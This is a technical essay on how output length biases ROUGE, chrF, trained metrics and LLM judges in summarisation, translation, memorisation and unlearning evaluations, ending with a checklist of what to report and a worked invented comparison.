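Whether ROUGE agrees with people depends on what those people were asked to do. Liu and colleagues had the same pool of crowd workers rate CNN/DailyMail summaries from 1 to 5 in three ways: without seeing the article, after reading it, and by similarity to the reference. The last column of the table gives their human fact counts without the length penalty described earlier.

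| Summaries | Words | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Similarity to the reference | Reference facts included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% |
| Dataset references | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | not rated | not rated |

Workers who read the article preferred GPT-3's summaries to BART's, but workers who compared the summaries with the reference preferred BART's. Length can't explain this reversal, because the two models' summaries had the same average length. Like the second group, ROUGE measures similarity to the reference. Across 12 fine-tuned systems, ROUGE-1 F1 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with rated similarity to the reference and −0.21 with ratings based on the article.

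Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the ratings based on the article are right and ROUGE is wrong. Across the 12 systems, ratings by workers who had seen the article had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings by workers who hadn't. A worker without the article can't know whether a summary covers the main points, so the second set of ratings must reflect general taste. Both sets also correlated with summary length, at 0.88 and 0.83. A preference study can therefore have its own length bias, and some of GPT-3's advantage may come from raters liking its style.

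Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test reference-based metrics against reference-based human judgements. That is a fair test of whether ROUGE does what its designers intended, but it doesn't help show which model writes better summaries unless the references reflect what readers want.

### Human comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *References Matter*, three graduate students rated summaries of 48 documents by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, two smaller open models and people. Claude's summaries averaged 4.26 for relevance and the human summaries averaged 4.22, a negligible difference. The models' summaries were generally as coherent and fluent as the human ones, or more so. Overlap and other reference-based metrics had little or no correlation with the ratings of individual summaries. The correlations were higher for outputs of systems from 2017 to 2019, which fits earlier findings that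 metrics correlate less with human judgement as outputs improve.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the opposite about the references. It compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 1,820 sources were Chinese novels, research papers, news, scientific talks and EU laws. Three screened annotators ranked all six summaries of each source without knowing who wrote them. The human summary ranked above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. Human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude led on coherence.

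The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, so a preference for longer text would have helped the models. To check whether the models had seen the references in training, the researchers commissioned 120 new summaries, and the human summaries' lead over the models' in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

Differences in the references probably explain much of the conflict with Zhang and colleagues. Many of the references in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* are finished texts by editors, scientists and officials, whereas those in CNN/DailyMail and XSum are by-products of web pages. When the references are better than the models' outputs, resembling them is at least a sensible goal. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports no comparison between ROUGE and the human rankings, so it doesn't show that ROUGE would rank the five models correctly.

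*Information Satisfaction* (2026) compares ROUGE F1 with people's choices on summaries of retrieved research papers. Agreement was 0.03 to 0.12, close to chance. But the references were the papers' titles joined together, which almost no good summary would resemble. Two LLM judges did no better, at −0.04 and −0.10, and the choice of references doesn't explain their low agreement.

### Is extra text always a fault?

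Summaries with the same ROUGE score can differ in how much of the reference content they include. Liu and colleagues found that two fine-tuned systems, GSum and GLOBAL, have almost the same ROUGE-1 F1 on CNN/DailyMail (45.5 and 45.2), but GSum's summaries contain 44.5% of the reference facts and GLOBAL's contain 36.4%. GSum's summaries are also longer, averaging 77.6 words against 55.5 for GLOBAL and 54.9 for the references. After the length penalty, the fact scores are nearly equal, at 34.9 and 34.1.

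So GSum's readers get about a fifth more of the facts but read 40% more text. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the reader, and F1 hides this choice because it trades recall against precision at a fixed rate. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for reporting length as a separate quality of a summary. Their argument seems right, and it also applies to the length-corrected scores, which use a different fixed rate.

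For translation, extra text looks like a clearer fault, because the source determines the content. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the translations that eight language models produced for the 2024 WMT contest, in eight language pairs. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag when a model refused to translate, offered several translations, or added comments. GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost never did any of these, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did them most.

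Among the outputs with comments or alternatives, 83% offered several translations, usually with a note on when each would fit, mainly because the source text was short and lacked context. "It's light", for example, may refer to weight or brightness, and many languages use different words for the two. Giving both translations may help a person asking a chatbot more than a confident guess would, but a company that pastes the output into subtitles can't use that answer.

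Neither the automatic metric nor the human protocol distinguished these cases. In the human protocol, annotators mark errors and add up penalties, so lower scores are better. They marked the verbose outputs mostly as additions, omissions or non-translations, at 5 to 25 points each. Briakou and colleagues recomputed the scores without the source segments where any model had been verbose, which were fewer than 13% of the total.

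| Model, English to German | Human error score, all segments | Without verbose segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Mistral Large | 1.93 | 1.82 |

GPT-4 drops from first to third of the four, although its score hardly changes. On MetricX-23, a trained metric, Gemini is in the top group for two of the eight language pairs before the change and six after it.

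Briakou and colleagues describe the original rankings as unfair to verbose models. That is convincing when a model adds alternative translations or comments, but much less so when it refuses to translate, which was the most common form of verbosity. A refusal leaves the user with no translation, so dropping the segment hides a failure that the other models avoided. Separate results for refusals and alternatives would show how much of Gemini's gain is deserved.

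### Do LLM judges have the same weakness?

LLM judges are the obvious replacement for ROUGE because they don't need a reference and can recognise a paraphrase, but they are usually biased towards longer outputs. Borisov and colleagues review evidence that GPT-4 as a judge favours longer answers of comparable quality, and sometimes longer answers that are wrong. An evaluator who switches from ROUGE to such a judge may go from penalising overlong few-shot outputs to rewarding them.

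*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for content. The researchers paired each answer with a longer version that was no better, and with a truncated version that was less complete. A model that judges only quality should have no preference between the original and the longer version, or slightly prefer the original, and should reject the truncated one. Three judges favoured the longer version, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the original, at −0.12. All four picked the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they do recognise content, but most also reward padding.

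AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, corrects for answer length with a length-controlled win rate. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer and how much longer it is than the baseline's. It then removes the length term and computes the win rate that the rest of the regression predicts. Suppose a model wins 62% of its comparisons, which is 0.49 on the regression's log-odds scale. If the regression attributes 0.30 of this to longer answers, 0.19 remains, and the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

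According to Borisov and colleagues, the correction makes the benchmark harder to manipulate with longer answers and brings its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. Like the corrections for ROUGE, it can discount useful extra facts as well as padding. It also doesn't correct the judge's other biases.

Fang and colleagues kept summaries near 100 words and asked nine language models, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, to choose between a human summary and a machine one, showing each pair in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for the machine summary was stronger when it shared fewer words with the human one.

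This could be a bias towards machine prose or a sound judgement, since half of the material comes from CNN/DailyMail, where people also tend to prefer model summaries to the references. Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings that would show which.

Stronger judges chose differently in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. The five models judged each other's summaries but not their own, and they ranked the human summary above a given model's 70% to 95% of the time, although the human summary was usually shorter. They agreed with the human majority on 72% to 84% of pairs. The prompt asked for separate scores on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, which may have helped.

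### Length bias in trained metrics

Trained metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, which learn from human ratings, are the other common replacement for ROUGE. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared trained metrics that rate a translation against its source, without a reference, with LLM judges that list errors.

The first experiment joined up to five consecutive segments of professionally corrected translations, so each longer passage added only correct text. All six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the one-segment passages in all ten languages. The trained metric MetricX-24 dropped by 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale, as much as it would for one or two minor errors.

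This effect does little harm when every system translates the same passages, because all of them lose points. Bias between two translations of the same passage is more harmful. The researchers therefore generated pairs of paraphrases of different lengths and kept the 1,759 pairs that two bilingual annotators both rated as equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter paraphrase higher in half of the pairs.

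| Metric | Shorter one preferred, from English | Shorter one preferred, into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX-24 (trained) | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi (trained) | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL (trained) | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The trained metrics slightly favour shorter translations and Gemini clearly favours longer ones, so replacing one with the other could reverse a close ranking. *Penalizing Length* traces MetricX-24's bias towards shorter translations to its training data, which contains few long texts without errors. Larger versions of the metric were no less biased. Training it to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying by the length, reduced the bias for passages of more than three segments. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also call this length normalisation, a third meaning of the term.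 Giving the metric a reference also weakened the bias but did not remove it.

### The case for overlap metrics

*References Matter* surveyed recent summarisation papers and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore, the next most common metric, in 44%. Habit is one reason, but overlap metrics also have practical advantages. They cost almost nothing to run and adapt easily to other languages. Anyone using the same code and settings can reproduce their results exactly, whereas the model behind an LLM judge may change or disappear. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) chooses reference-based scoring over human and LLM judges for its efficiency, reproducibility and low cost.

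Overlap scores also agree with people much better on a system's average quality than on the quality of a single output. The table shows rank correlations with the human fact counts of Liu and colleagues. SamSum is a dataset of chat conversations with summaries, and the judge is the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Dataset | ROUGE-1, systems | ROUGE-1, single summaries | GPT-4 judge, systems | GPT-4 judge, single summaries |
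| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| XSum | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| SamSum | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

ROUGE-1 matches or beats the judge in every column. Averaging over hundreds of outputs evens out chance variation in whether a summary uses the reference's words. It can't remove a consistent difference between systems, such as writing too much or paraphrasing more, which is how few-shot models usually differ from fine-tuned ones.

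The table probably makes ROUGE look somewhat better than it is. Both the ROUGE scores and the fact counts in it measure recall, which favours longer summaries. With F1 scores and length-penalised fact counts, the correlation for ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail was 0.64. The fact counts also use the reference as the standard, which favours ROUGE over a judge.

System averages are least reliable when systems are close. Liu and colleagues sorted the 66 pairs of CNN/DailyMail systems by the difference in their fact counts and split them into six groups of 11. In the closest group, ROUGE-1 recall ordered six pairs correctly and five incorrectly. It ordered nine correctly in the next group and all 11 in each of the other four.

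Human evaluation often can't separate close systems either. If two systems differ by one or two points of ROUGE-1 recall, a study of 100 articles, which is at least the typical size, has only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference in fact counts. With 500 articles, the chance is about 50%. Replacing ROUGE with a small human study may therefore avoid the bias but fail to show which system is better.

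Better references would address some of the bias. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* replaces the datasets' references with summaries written by large language models, which are quick to produce and, according to the paper, better than the originals. But a system from the same family as the model that wrote the references, or one trained on that model's outputs, could then gain points for its style alone, much as BRIO did with the highlights on news websites.

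## Where are overlap metrics still usable, and what should be reported with them?

Overlap metrics work best when a researcher wants to measure shared wording. Researchers can also use them to compare systems that produce outputs of similar length and learned from the same kind of reference.

### Measuring copied text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can breach privacy or copyright. To test for this, researchers give a model the beginning of a training document and compare its continuation with the real one. Overlap scores suit this test because they give little credit for paraphrase, which is a fault when judging summaries but helps when looking for literal copies.

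These tests commonly prompt the model with 50 tokens of a document and compare its output with the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Most count only exact matches, so they miss a copy with one changed word. Such a copy still gets a nearly perfect overlap score.

Recall is a better measure of copying than precision or F1 because it gives the share of the original text that the model reproduced. Recall divides the number of matching words by the length of the original text, while precision divides it by the length of the output. Suppose the real continuation has 50 words, and a model reproduces 40 of them and then adds 60 words that match nothing. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.53. Another model that writes five correct words and stops has a precision of 1.00 and a recall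 of 0.10.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) chose recall for this reason in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. Their method trains a model to reconstruct a text and treats success as evidence that the text was in its original training data. A model can raise its recall by writing more but not by writing less, so they also penalise outputs shorter than 67% or longer than 150% of the reference. An output 1.5 times as long as the reference keeps its whole score, and one 1.6 times as long keeps 63%.

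Outside training, it is simpler to make every model generate as many tokens as the real continuation has. Precision, recall and F1 are then nearly equal, and where a model would normally stop no longer affects its scores. If one evaluator allows 128 tokens and another 512, the same model can get a higher recall from the second without having memorised anything more.

Unbroken runs of words are more informative about literal copying than ROUGE-L, which allows gaps between matching words. When Llama 2 7B continued passages from books, its outputs shared an average of 46 words in order with the real text, a little under a fifth of it. Only 1.5% of the runs of three or more words matched. This measure is very strict because it includes long runs, but the difference suggests that much of the ROUGE-L overlap was scattered common words.

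*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tests AMALIA, a Portuguese model, for copying by counting how many words match before the first difference. The count was six or fewer in over 99% of samples. BLEU scores on runs of four words stayed below 0.169, which is hard to interpret alone because texts on one subject share phrases. The researchers therefore ran the same test on EuroLLM, from which AMALIA was developed. The scores were similar, so the additional training had not led to noticeably more copying.

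*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) shows why such a baseline matters. Its developers gave a multilingual model the first half of each of 965 training documents and scored its continuation against the second half with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs. Some short documents of about 75 words had raised scores, which the developers attributed to shared subject matter rather than copying.

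Overlap is evidence of memorisation, but not proof. Yin and colleagues tested a simpler detector that samples 32 continuations and measures their overlap with the real text. On book passages its AUROC was 0.74, against 0.63 for the best detector that used the model's probabilities. On a harder set of Wikipedia articles, the overlap detector's AUROC was only 0.54, close to guessing.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

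Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses what it learned from particular texts. Researchers often prompt the changed model with the start of such a text and treat low overlap between its output and the rest of the text as a sign of forgetting.

One widely used test of this kind, VerbMem, comes from MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. *Replay What Matters* (2026) defines it with ROUGE-L F1, while *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) uses ROUGE-L recall. The model that copied 40 words and then added 60 would score 0.53 on F1 and 0.80 on recall. Fixing the output length removes most of this difference and prevents a model from appearing to forget just because unlearning made its answers shorter.

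Overlap metrics are less reliable when the aim is to remove a fact rather than a passage. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 measures of forgetting in *OpenUnlearning*, using 30 models trained on facts about fictional authors and 30 trained without them. ROUGE separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79. Extraction strength, which measures how little of the answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly, reached 0.92. It also doesn't depend on how much the model writes, because the researcher supplies the first part of the answer and checks only the remainder.

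ROUGE does worse partly because it rewards words unrelated to the fact. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives an example in which unimportant words raise recall to 0.5. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes the same problem with false answers that copy the sentence structure of the true one. ROUGE-L recall is still used for short answers, but *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports it with extraction strength and two other measures, which is a sensible precaution.

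### Comparing systems that write at similar lengths

Fine-tuned models trained on the same references tend to write in a similar style and at a similar length, so overlap scores are fairer for comparing them with each other than for comparing a mixture of fine-tuned and few-shot models. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, chrF and the trained metric BLEURT ranked their fine-tuned models in much the same order on most datasets, though the rankings agreed less where the models had similar scores.

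For example, in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small models to answer instructions in Nepali written in the Latin alphabet. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and tested it on 1,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B both wrote 79% of the reference length on average. Their chrF++ scores were 30.51 and 30.61, and their BLEU scores were also nearly equal.

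The models did differ in likelihood, which Pant and colleagues measured in bits per byte. This score measures how improbable the reference text is under a model, per byte of text, so lower is better. Llama scored 0.779 and Qwen 0.821, and Llama scored lower in every training run. Likelihood doesn't depend on the length of a model's own outputs, but the calculation leaves out the end token, so it can't show whether a model fails to stop. There were no human ratings to show whether Llama's answers were better.

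Even here, small differences in output length seem to have affected chrF++. The table lists the separate training runs of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B in order of output length, shortest first.

| Model | Length ratio | chrF++ | ROUGE-L F1 | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 29.97 | 0.207 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 30.19 | 0.201 | 0.780 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83 | 31.38 | 0.200 | 0.778 |
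| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 30.78 | 0.208 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 30.79 | 0.211 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 32.00 | 0.212 | 0.724 |

For both Llama models, the run with the longest outputs had the highest chrF++, by more than a point, while likelihood hardly changed. The runs with the longest outputs also scored highest for Qwen and Gemma-2-2B, though Qwen's lead was only about half a point. The two Llama models differ by only 0.68 points on average, and the smaller model's run with the longest outputs beats two runs of the larger. ROUGE-L F1 shows no such pattern, probably because chrF++ usually gives extra weight to recall. Three runs per model is weak evidence, and some of the longer answers may really have been better. Still, a chrF++ difference of about one point means little unless the length ratios agree to within a few percentage points.

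Variation between training runs also matters. Gemma scored 1.5 points below Llama-3.2-3B on chrF++. The gap was clear when Pant and colleagues resampled the test examples, but not when they accounted for variation between the three runs.

### Monitoring training, and how many examples it takes

Developers can use overlap scores to check a model every few hours during training, which is too often to commission human ratings. The scores are quick to compute, and each check can use the same prompt, test set and token cap. Developers should plot the length ratio beside the score, because training can change when a model stops generating, as it did in the Baidu experiment.

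Maynez and colleagues tested how small a test set can be while still ranking models reliably. Many times over, they drew random examples from each dataset and ran a significance test on the scores of every pair of models, recording how often a pair was indistinguishable. Rankings were stable with 500 examples on most datasets and with 100 on some, although separating models with close scores took more.

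A stable ranking can still be wrong, because the test shows only whether two sets of scores differ. Suppose two models write equally good summaries, but one scores 4 points lower because it writes too much. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 15 points per article, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5 points with 100 articles, 0.7 with 500 and 0.15 with 10,000. Adding articles therefore makes the researcher more confident in a difference caused by length rather than quality.

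The figure of 500 may also be too low for comparing similar models. The experiment's four one-exemplar and six fine-tuned settings form 45 pairs, of which 24 compare a one-exemplar model with a fine-tuned one. The scores in those 24 pairs are often far apart, partly because of length.

Maynez and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed budget over several small test sets. In their example, a ranking has a 10% chance of being wrong with 500 examples and 5% with 1,000. With 500 examples from each of two tasks, the chance that both rankings are wrong is only 1% if the errors are independent. But a few-shot model that writes too much on every task will lose on every task, and adding tasks won't reveal the problem.

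### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge how far length has affected a comparison:

- The length ratio of each system, with the median and a measure of spread, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. A few runaway outputs can distort the mean.
- The token cap and the share of outputs that reach it. The share of references longer than the cap matters too, since no model can match those in full. In the Nepali study it was 9–12%. Empty outputs also belong here. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B returned nothing for 141 of the 1,000 prompts in one format.
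- The exact trimming rule, applied to every system, because a rule written for one prompt format may miss the excess text of another model.
- Scores before and after trimming. The difference shows how much a model lost by failing to stop.
- Precision and recall as well as F1. Two systems can have the same F1 when one leaves things out and the other adds too much.
- A floor for each system, such as the score of its outputs against the references for other inputs, since longer outputs match more common words by chance.
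- The name and version of the scoring package, and its settings.

Grusky found that only 20% of the papers he reviewed gave enough detail for someone else to reproduce their ROUGE scores. Only 5% listed the settings, and 35% named the software. Of the software citations, 76% were to packages that compute some scores incorrectly.

He also scored one simple system, which takes the first three sentences of each CNN/DailyMail article, under different settings. The table shows how much each score changed, on a scale of 0 to 100.

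| Change in the calculation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove stopwords | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Don't split summaries into sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| Use β = 1.2 instead of F1 | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Use recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| For comparison: average gap between the top five models | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

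Every change in the table is larger than the average gap between leading models. Grusky raised the ROUGE-1 score of the same three sentences from 40.34 to 73.89 by combining a faulty package with favourable settings. The best published model scored 47.78.

The β = 1.2 setting comes from a Microsoft package that is standard for image captions. The package's code history suggests that a programmer confused two options of Lin's original script. Like any β above 1, this setting penalises long outputs less than β = 1 would.

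The package version matters because default settings change. One package turned stemming on by default in 2020. BART's developers had apparently used it earlier without stemming, so repeating their evaluation with the new default gives higher scores.

In their Nepali study, Pant and colleagues name their ROUGE package and its version, and say that they did not use stemming. Grusky tested the same version and found that it computes ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correctly without stemming. Its default ROUGE-L, which doesn't split texts into sentences, differed from the original script on 97% of outputs. Readers can therefore tell that the study's ROUGE-L scores should be treated with caution.

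### The list applied to an invented comparison

Suppose a researcher compares a fine-tuned model with a few-shot model on 500 news articles, each with a 25-word reference. The fine-tuned model always writes 20 words, 10 of which match the reference. The few-shot model writes 28 words with 11 matches on 400 articles. On the other 100, it writes until it hits the token cap, producing about 150 words with 15 matches.

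The researcher cuts every output at the first blank line. This restores 80 of the 100 runaway outputs to 28 words with 11 matches, but misses the other 20, which continue on the same line. To find the floor, she scores each output against the reference for a different article. An output of 20 words then has 4 matches, one of 28 words has 5 and one of 150 words has 10. All scores in the table are single-word scores averaged over the 500 articles.

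| | Fine-tuned | Few-shot, full output | Few-shot, trimmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length ratio | 0.80 | 2.10 | 1.32 |
| Median length ratio | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Outputs of about 150 words | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| F1 against another article's reference | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The F1 gap is 7.8 points on the full outputs and 3.9 after trimming, so half of it arose because the few-shot model failed to stop. The difference between the mean and median length ratios shows that this happened in a minority of outputs. Subtracting the floors leaves the fine-tuned model 4.7 points ahead, so chance matches don't explain its remaining lead.

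Precision and recall show that the few-shot summaries lead because they cover more of the reference, though they also contain more words that the reference lacks. Those words could be padding, useful detail or the same facts in different wording, and none of the scores distinguishes between them.

The settings could also change the size of the gap. With β = 1.2, the gap after trimming would be 2.5 points instead of 3.9. If the researcher had scored the few-shot model without stemming but copied the fine-tuned score from a paper that used it, the mismatch could account for more than a point of the gap.

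She can report that the fine-tuned model's summaries are closer to the references in wording and length. To find out which summaries are better, she would have to show the trimmed outputs and the articles to readers.
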